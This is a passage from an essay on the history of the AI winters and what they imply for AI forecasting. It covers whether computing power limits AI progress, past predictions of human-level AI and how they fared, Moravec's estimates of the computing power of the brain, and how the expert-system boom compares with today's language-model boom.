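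Forethought also objects to borrowing estimates from manufacturing. At an elasticity of about 0.7, even unlimited research labor would make AI software improve only about six times as fast, a limit Forethought considers implausibly low. It argues that elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods, because people find ways to make better use of whatever they have most of. This may have happened in AI during the lean decades, when researchers with slow computers wrote rules by hand and devised clever search methods, which took a lot of thought but little computing.

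In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill conclude that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realize. They recommend experiments as the best way to improve the evidence. An experiment could, for example, give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their results.

### What if computing power grows more slowly?

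Another way to estimate the effect of a shortage is to ask what would happen to current AI if computing power grew more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using the time horizon, a measure developed by the research organization METR. An AI system with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

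In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. The methods improve through experiments, which also need computing power, so a slowdown in computing power limits the training of new systems and delays better methods. Because computing power and time horizons had both grown at steady rates, the researchers concluded that the two growth rates were proportional, so that if computing power grew half as fast, time horizons would too.

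The researchers tested the first step by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same methods, so training compute should explain most of the differences between them. The time horizon rose in proportion to training compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute nearly tripled it. The relationship fitted the data well, but the researchers did not consider two families decisive, and the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models.

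They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows after about 2028. Systems would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the systems had to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay would be seven years instead of four. Easier goals would be delayed less because systems would reach more of them before the slowdown begins. When the researchers allowed for shrinking gains from training, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

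Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that only experiments limit improvements in methods. As a check, they added human researchers and found that halving the growth of computing power would then reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. But they still assume that AI researchers cannot replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu could not settle whether that is true. The forecast therefore cannot count as independent evidence that computing power is the bottleneck.

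Newer results also show faster growth than the trend behind the projected delay. METR (2026) reported that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, while a doubling every seven months would give a factor of 2.4. If this continues, AI systems may reach one-month tasks before any slowdown and avoid the delay. However, one of METR's researchers warned that people overstate the precision of these measurements.

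### From today's companies to the laboratories of 1975

We can infer little from these results about how much researchers in 1975 would have gained from faster computers. Companies today train neural networks, which improve fairly predictably with more computing power. Most AI programs in 1975 were symbolic and involved no training, so a faster machine produced answers sooner but added no knowledge to the program. The methods that gain most from computing power today would also have looked unimpressive on the small machines of the time.

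A 1-MIPS computer would have needed about 16,000 years to train AlexNet, even if each instruction completed one operation, and companies now train far larger networks. Forethought warns that economists often estimate elasticities from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. Nobody can safely extend such an estimate across many powers of ten in either direction.

Whitfill and Wu's method would also be hard to apply to 1975. It assumes that companies choose the cheapest combination of staff and computers, but a university laboratory took whatever its sponsor would pay for. A grant might cover a PDP-10 and no extra staff, or several students who had to share an old machine. The ratio of people to computers in such a laboratory therefore reflects its sponsor's rules more than what the research needed.

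The model behind the time horizon forecast also fails to distinguish one large computer from many small ones. From 1960 to 1990, the total computing power for AI research grew rapidly because researchers had many more machines, but the power available to a single experiment hardly grew. Which of these matters depends on whether each important experiment needs a large machine. Moravec's lottery ticket analogy suggests that both the number and the size of machines mattered, but neither he nor the later researchers measured how much.

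### People and ideas that AI lost

Laboratories that had to wait for money could later buy computers at lower prices, but waiting did not make up for the students they had been unable to take on. Haigh found no sign that established AI faculty left for other fields in large numbers during the second winter, or that universities dropped their AI courses. But grants became harder to get, which meant fewer opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Total attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999, and recovered fully only in the early 2010s.

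Conference attendance exaggerates the loss of researchers, since many attendees in 1986 came from companies hoping to profit from expert systems. There is no good count of the students who would have joined AI with steadier funding. Some researchers also left for reasons other than money. Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, turned to software design after becoming a critic of his own early work.

A funding cut can disrupt the training of researchers for longer than the cut itself lasts. Doctoral students learn many practical skills by working beside experienced researchers, and some later train students of their own. A laboratory that goes five years without new students may therefore still be short of supervisors ten years later. This would make the delay from a winter longer than the few years inferred from hardware prices, but nobody has measured how much longer.

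The neglect of neural networks was probably the most damaging mistake of the period, but the winters did not cause it. In an influential 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of adjustable connections could recognize only a limited range of patterns. Money was plentiful in the boom of the 1980s, but Elaine Rich still dismissed the approach in her 1983 textbook, on the grounds that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met with any success. If sponsors had given AI more money in those years, the leading laboratories would probably have spent most of it on symbolic programs.

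Some companies evidently overlooked neural networks for too long. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students spent a summer applying them to speech recognition at Microsoft. According to Communications of the ACM, within months they matched a system that the company had been developing for more than a decade. This suggests that Microsoft could have had the same result at least a little earlier if it had taken the approach seriously. It does not show that the result was possible in the 1990s, when computers were much slower.

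### What AI gained from the second winter

Haigh argues that AI became more interesting after people stopped caring about it, because the loss of faith in expert systems made room for other approaches. Rodney Brooks built robots that reacted to their surroundings without first working out a detailed plan. Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which represent uncertain beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. By the mid-1990s, the standard textbook treated probability as central and had a chapter on neural networks.

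Senator also describes new directions that researchers took after the bust, hoping that programs could learn from data and so avoid the cost of writing rules by hand. But both histories show that many of these ideas were older than the winter. IBM's work on statistical speech recognition began in the 1970s, Pearl was working on Bayesian networks by the mid-1980s, and Hinton and two colleagues published their well-known paper on backpropagation in 1986. A major AI conference already had a section on machine learning and knowledge acquisition in 1987.

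The winter therefore helped spread these ideas more than it helped people invent them. A student in 1992 had less reason to specialize in expert systems than one in 1985, and a department had less reason to hire in that area. Researchers might have made the same change under steady funding, since the weaknesses of expert systems were becoming obvious. The change could have taken longer, because laboratories with large grants for expert systems would have had good reason to continue that work.

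The new approaches also depended on money from outside AI. IBM hoped that speech recognition would create a market for its mainframes. It had training data from an antitrust case, in which it had converted 100 million words of legal documents into machine-readable form for its defense. Bell Laboratories paid for LeCun's work on reading digits, which went into commercial check-reading machines in 1996. Researchers who had never relied on AI sponsors were harmed little when those sponsors lost interest.

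### Canadian funding for neural networks

Canada is the best-known sponsor to have supported neural networks when they were unpopular. Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on President Reagan's missile defense program. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) had also offered him a fellowship, and Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019) quotes him as saying that he would never have moved to Canada without it.

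In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception program. CIFAR (2024) presents this as the moment when the winter began to end for neural networks. The program reportedly received about $10 million over ten years, a fiftieth of the sum reported for Cyc. It connected researchers at different universities. CIFAR renewed it in 2008 and three times since, according to *Learning in Machines & Brains*, the institute's page for the program under its current name.

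Most of this evidence comes from the sponsor or from Hinton, who was one of its fellows for many years. Other groups also continued neural network research, including LeCun's at New York University and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Switzerland, and a conference devoted largely to the subject had met since 1987. Still, Hinton and two of his Toronto students built AlexNet, so it is reasonable to give Canadian funding some credit for the breakthrough of 2012. It is harder to say how long the breakthrough would have taken without that funding.

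An earlier program like the Canadian one could have kept more people working on neural networks in the 1990s, but it could not have made AlexNet possible a decade earlier. Assuming the price of the necessary computing power fell steadily between 1990 and 2000, it was still about $60 million to $150 million in 1994, several times what the Canadian program received in its first ten years.

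## What do the winters teach about claims that a breakthrough is near?

People draw two opposite lessons from the AI winters. Some conclude that the next promise of human-level AI deserves little belief, because leading researchers have made such promises before and been wrong. Others conclude that those researchers failed because their machines were far too weak, so their failures are weak evidence about claims made with vastly more computing power. Both lessons are partly right, because the past failures give reason to doubt the forecasters but don't show what the technology can do now.

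### What the pioneers predicted

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many well-known forecasts to their original sources. He found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, though later writers often exaggerate it.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
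| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a person can do | 1980 | No such machines by 1980 |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | Machines tackle the hardest problems of science | 1978 | No such machines by 1978 |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Still unsolved 30 years later |

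Simon delivered the 1957 speech, which he wrote with Newell, according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Their chess prediction came true 30 years late. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue played chess like a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, while a typical AI laboratory in 1967 had about 1 MIPS or less. Better programs would not have closed the gap, since a modern program needs 68 MIPS to match Kasparov even by the lower of hippke's estimates. Chess is the best single case for the second lesson because researchers reached the goal on strong machines after missing it on weak ones.

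Simon's 1960 forecast seems to me as bold as its reputation, though Muehlhauser is less sure than most writers that it was about human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve working flexibly in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But he still claimed that machines would be technically able to do these jobs. He expected people to keep them because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that people will specialize in the work where machines have the smallest lead, even if machines can do all of it.

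A prediction that *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970 deserves much less weight. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and a researcher who had spent time with Darrach said many of his quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

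Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, kept revising his predictions. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. By 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years, which was about 15 years later than his first date.

Other insiders were more cautious. J. C. R. Licklider, who later ran ARPA's computing office, reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. The 27 percent were wrong, and so were the 32 percent, unless one sets a low bar for adult intelligence, but the 42 percent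 could still be right.

Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that, like AI forecasts of the same era, predictions about graphics, databases, scientific computing and communication by computer were too optimistic, but that these predictions eventually came true. A reader in 1975 who dismissed all bold claims about computers would have been wrong about most of these fields.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful expert systems, so the bust that followed is weak evidence about human-level AI. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. In all three, they calculated when computers would match the estimated computing power of the brain.

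Some exaggeration came from the need for money. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT recalled that when AI funding was hard to get, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". A funding drought can make forecasts less reliable because it gives researchers more reason to promise quick results.

### Could people at the time have known better?

The optimists misjudged their machines as well as their methods. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said he thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser cites a comparison in which a 2015 Samsung smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

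Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, was on the same panel and was much more doubtful. He observed that computers did one small operation at a time, while a large part of the brain was active at once, so pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. He also thought nobody could program a machine to imitate the brain without a far more detailed description of how the brain worked. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

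John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories who said he was no expert on computers, was not persuaded either. When Minsky offered to bet that the 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to collect. A few years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the AI methods of the time in a report for RAND. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons.

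Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists if he had studied the field for less than 15 hours, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. Nobody can test that guess, and he admits that he reads Dreyfus already knowing what happened next. But the sceptics' arguments were available in print and did not depend on hindsight.

### Do forecasters always say 20 years?

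According to a popular joke, human-level AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on 95 forecasts that gave a date and found that 34 of them (36 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future. They found little support for the claim that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected date of death.

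Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, so Moravec, Good and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post of the same title, and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

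Armstrong then divided the forecasts by the forecasters' occupation. AGI researchers work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

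He warned that the data were extremely sparse, but the differences suggest that a forecast depends heavily on who makes it. People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it, so AGI researchers will give optimistic forecasts in surveys even if their work gives them no special insight. The collection may also be unrepresentative. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of the 65 forecasts in a later version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012.

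Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 forecasts that had already failed resembled the rest, and took this as a sign that newer forecasts might share the same faults. That comparison, too, is weak evidence of how often newer forecasts will fail, because it rests on only 15 failures, mostly from before the second winter. A forecast from 2005 that AI was 20 years away could not have failed by 2012, however bad it was.

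Their paper also explains why such forecasts tend to be poor. Experts do well at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years gets no feedback for most of a career. Armstrong and Sotala also separate "grind", steady work whose duration managers can estimate fairly well, from "insight", a new idea that nobody can schedule. Forecasts based on Moore's law assume that AI needs only grind. They are valid only if the forecaster has shown that no new insights are needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

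### What a failure on a weak machine is worth

A small calculation shows how both lessons can be right. Suppose a reader starts with a 50 percent chance that human-level AI is feasible, meaning that researchers could build it if they had far more computing power. If it is infeasible, every attempt will fail. If it is feasible, an attempt at 1 MIPS will still fail almost every time, say 99 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives:

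**chance that AI is feasible, after a failure = (0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) = 49.7 percent**

The failure lowers the chance by only 0.3 percentage points, because failure was nearly certain either way. Failures become more informative as machines approach the necessary computing power.

| Chance of failure if AI is feasible | Chance that AI is feasible, after one failure |
|---|---|
| 99% | 49.7% |
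| 90% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 16.7% |

Thirty projects that all fail because their computers are too slow are not independent, so we may learn hardly more from them than from one. If thirty failures at 1 MIPS were independent, they would lower the chance to about 43 percent.

The calculation is not a reason to dismiss failures that had other causes. The high cost of maintaining expert systems is still evidence against building AI from hand-written rules, although it is weak evidence about programs that learn.

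The same record is much stronger evidence against the forecasters. Suppose a good judge would confidently predict success on a hopelessly weak machine only 10 percent of the time, while a poor judge would do so 60 percent of the time. If a forecaster initially seems equally likely to be either, one such prediction lowers the chance that the forecaster is a good judge from 50 percent to 14 percent (0.1 ÷ 0.7). Weak hardware doesn't excuse the prediction, because a good judge would have seen that the hardware was too weak.

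That loss of trust means the forecaster's next prediction should change a reader's estimate less. Suppose the reader gives a breakthrough within ten years a 20 percent chance, and the forecaster then announces that one is coming. A good judge would announce a breakthrough 80 percent of the time if one were coming and 10 percent of the time if not. A poor judge would announce one 60 percent of the time in either case. If the forecaster had an even chance of being a good judge, the announcement would raise the reader's estimate to 33 percent. If that chance were only 14 percent, the estimate would rise to 23 percent.

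These probabilities are only illustrative, and today's forecasters are mostly different people from Simon and Minsky. How much the earlier failed predictions should count against them depends on whether they reason in the same way. Today's forecasters get better feedback. For example, a researcher who predicts the length of task that AI systems will be able to complete next year can check the prediction then.

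Modern experts' forecasts can already be partly tested. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers estimated when AI would reach many specific milestones. Levermore (2023) scored the answers after about six years and judged that AI had advanced faster than the researchers had expected in writing text and code, but more slowly in games and robotics. The researchers therefore erred in both directions, unlike the pioneers.

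### Moravec's forecast for the 2020s

Moravec's 1998 forecast is a good test of the argument from computing power because it is specific. He predicted that before 2030, home computers costing about $1,000 would reach 100 million MIPS, his estimate of what it takes to match the human brain.

He arrived at the number by comparing the eye with robot vision. The human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 100 million MIPS.

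This was not his first attempt. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his own account from 2004, shows how the estimate changed.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, in a project on the scale of the Apollo program | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | — | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | About 2000 |
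| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |

The early predicted dates depended on enormous projects that nobody funded, so they did not fail in the same way as Simon's. But the estimate of the computing power required grew a hundredfold. One tenfold increase came from scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by volume instead of by number of nerve cells, which shows how uncertain any such estimate is.

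Moravec was about right on raw speed. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, came out in 2025 with a list price of $1,999, roughly what $1,000 in 1998 is worth after inflation. It can do about 105 trillion operations on decimal numbers per second. If one operation counts as one instruction, that is slightly more than 100 million MIPS. AI programs had about 500 MIPS in 1998, so computing power doubled about every 18 months on average over those 27 years. That was slower than the yearly doubling Moravec saw in the 1990s, but fast enough to meet his deadline.

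Moravec's prediction looks less accurate by a stricter standard. The card reaches this speed only on work that thousands of small processors can share, and Moravec distinguished such specialized power from general-purpose speed. The main processor in a good home computer manages a few hundred thousand MIPS on common tests, several hundred times less than he predicted. He also expected memory to keep pace with speed, and estimated that the brain holds 100 million megabytes, about 3,000 times the card's 32,000.

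Supercomputers passed 100 trillion operations per second in about 2005, but no human-level AI followed. Moravec had predicted that their owners would use them for physical simulations, so this is only weak evidence that the hardware was insufficient. But by late 2026, no $1,000 home computer could match a person's general abilities either. If his estimate of the brain is right, such a machine still lacks something other than speed, perhaps memory or better programs. He expected human abilities to take longer than the hardware, and thought machines would master even the hardest ones, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within about half a century.

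Moravec did foresee how learning programs would work. He expected large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside robots, to do the training, and manufacturers to then copy the results into many smaller machines. AI companies now train their systems in much the same way, although the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips. His main mistake was to think that AI would have to wait for cheap computers because nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were available. Companies have since spent far more than that to train a single system, which they can then sell to millions of customers.

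### The expert-system boom and the language-model boom

If money and computing power are now plentiful, the old winters may be a poor guide to the present. Senator compared the boom in expert systems with the boom in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

| | Expert systems | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment | About $1 billion in 1985 | More than $252 billion in 2024, for all corporate AI |
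| Papers naming the technology in their titles at a leading AI conference | 8 in 1980 | 264 in 2025 |
| Source of knowledge | Rules that people wrote by hand | Text from the internet |
| Makers of the special hardware | Small companies selling mainly to research laboratories | Some of the world's richest companies, above all Nvidia |
| Main commercial worry | Cost of maintenance, and unreliable answers outside a narrow field | Trial projects that come to nothing |

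After inflation, the investment in 2024 was more than 80 times that of 1985. In the lean decades, Project MAC's $770,000 a year for AI was worth somewhat less than $8 million in 2024 dollars. Worldwide corporate investment in 2024 was more than 30,000 times as large. Project MAC was one laboratory, but ARPA supported only a few on that scale.

*We're not in an 'AI winter'* (Goldman, 2025) cites even larger figures from the research firm Gartner, which forecast that worldwide spending on AI would reach nearly $1.5 trillion in 2025 and pass $2 trillion in 2026. Much of this is spending on phones, personal computers and business equipment with AI features, so it is not directly comparable to research grants.

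Funding also no longer comes mainly from one agency. Several large companies compete, and they have paying customers. But they expect profits, which ARPA did not. A research agency can wait decades for results, while investors may leave as soon as they doubt that sales will ever cover the cost.

Senator sees some familiar signs. Expert systems often solved only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed illnesses, for example, did little for doctors because they spend little of their time on diagnosis. He cites an MIT project that found that 95 percent of companies' generative AI trials were failing, although 78 percent of organizations were using AI for at least one task. He recommends choosing technology to fit a business problem and expects language models to be most useful as parts of larger systems.

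He describes three ways in which a boom can end. In "disillusionment", inflated hopes collapse and a winter follows. In "realism", the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and cannot do. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. He thinks slow deflation is by far the most likely, but does not rule out that larger models will lead to AGI. His scheme is useful for describing a boom after it has ended, but it is hard to refute as a forecast because almost any outcome fits one of the three.

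### Would a new winter cut computing power?

A fall in investment would probably stop the growth of computing power before it reduced the amount available. Suppose companies have doubled their purchases of computing power every year and each chip lasts five years. Slightly more than half of their computing power is then less than a year old. If they stopped buying, they would still have 97 percent of it after one year, 90 percent after two and 77 percent after three.

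Researchers would notice the change sooner than these figures suggest, because they would have planned for eight times as much computing power after three years. Companies that rent their computers could lose access as soon as they stopped paying. But the chips would still exist, and their owners would have good reason to offer them to others for less. In the 1970s, too, the main AI laboratories survived on old machines. Moravec recalled that they "became a little shabby".

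The longer-term effects could be worse than in earlier winters, when other customers paid for most improvements in hardware. AI companies now buy a large share of the most advanced chips. If they stopped, chip makers would have less money and less reason to design faster ones, and price-performance might improve more slowly for everyone. The delays that Whitfill and colleagues estimated for a slowdown in computing power would then be more relevant than the experience of 1990.

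Senator notes that the cost of large models has drawn researchers from universities into industry. Those still at universities are already in a situation like that of most AI groups in the 1970s. A laboratory with a modest grant can buy graphics cards and train small networks, but it cannot repeat a leading company's largest training run. It could therefore invent a method that, like the transformer, shows its advantages mainly at large scale, and never find out how good it is.

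A winter might even help such groups, if bankrupt companies sold their chips cheaply and experienced staff went back to teaching. That would depend on government agencies continuing to fund university research, but in the second winter grants became harder to get just as hardware became cheap.

### Predictions of a new winter

Forecasts of failure deserve the same scrutiny as forecasts of success. In autumn 2025 there was much talk of another AI winter. Goldman reported in Fortune that investors were questioning startups more closely, that many companies' AI projects were stuck at the trial stage, and that the price of computing power was keeping out would-be competitors. Her colleague Jeremy Kahn saw "a few autumnal signs", but said they might precede either a long freeze or a brief cold snap.

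The people she interviewed mostly disagreed that a winter was coming. Rowan Curran of Forrester Research said large companies were correcting exaggerated hopes, not pulling back from AI. Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG called the period "early spring" and saw the unfinished trials as normal testing before a large investment. Both work for firms that advise companies on technology, so they have some interest in continued spending.

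A year later, no winter had begun. Spending on AI had not collapsed, and METR's measurements of time horizons showed that the systems had continued to improve. But one good year is too short to test a warning that gave no date. The AI winter that Drew McDermott imagined took several years to start coming true.

The evidence for a coming winter was also weaker than it looked, because trials often fail whenever companies try something new, not only before a bust. If many trials fail in 90 percent of booms that end in a winter and in 80 percent of those that don't, seeing such failures raises a 30 percent chance of winter to only 33 percent. A fall in chip orders, or several large companies abandoning data centers they had already started, would be much better evidence.

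A warning about investment is separate from a claim about what AI can do. Investors could lose money on a technology that keeps improving, as many did when internet companies collapsed around 2000. Progress could also stall while investors remain enthusiastic.

Experts still disagree widely about human-level AI. Forecasts published in 2026 range from a few years ahead to the middle of the century or later, and some people doubt that present methods will ever lead there. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A system that can do most office work on a computer may arrive long before one that can also repair a roof, and forecasters may call either one AGI. Their dates are comparable only if they refer to the same kind of system.

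### Questions to ask about a new claim

A claim that a breakthrough is near is easier to judge if it states how much computing power it assumes. Simon's 1960 forecast gave no figure, so his readers could not compare it with the machines of the day. Moravec's gave a figure and the reasoning behind it, so anyone who thinks matching the brain takes a thousand times more computing power can work out a new date. A claim that more computing power will be enough also needs an argument that no new ideas are necessary.

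The next question is whether that computing power exists, and if not, who will pay for it. Moravec's 1974 plan depended on a few billion dollars that no sponsor had offered. Unlike a claim that relies on a data center the company has already built, a claim that depends on investors paying for ten more can fail because of a winter, even if the technical reasoning is sound.

A reader can then ask what trend supports the claim and how far the forecaster has extended it. A trend in the price of computing power is evidence about future hardware, but it is evidence about what AI programs will be able to do only if ability on similar tasks has risen along with computing power, as it did in chess. Forecasters should also say how many measurements the trend is based on and whether it has continued since they first used it.

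A claim that a breakthrough is near should also specify what result would show it was wrong, and by when. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts, partly because they were often too vague to judge. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was easy to score, but their prediction in the same speech that critics would find aesthetic value in a computer's music was not, because they did not say which critics or how many. Someone who blames past failures on weak computers should be able to name a level of computing power at which another failure would count against the claim.
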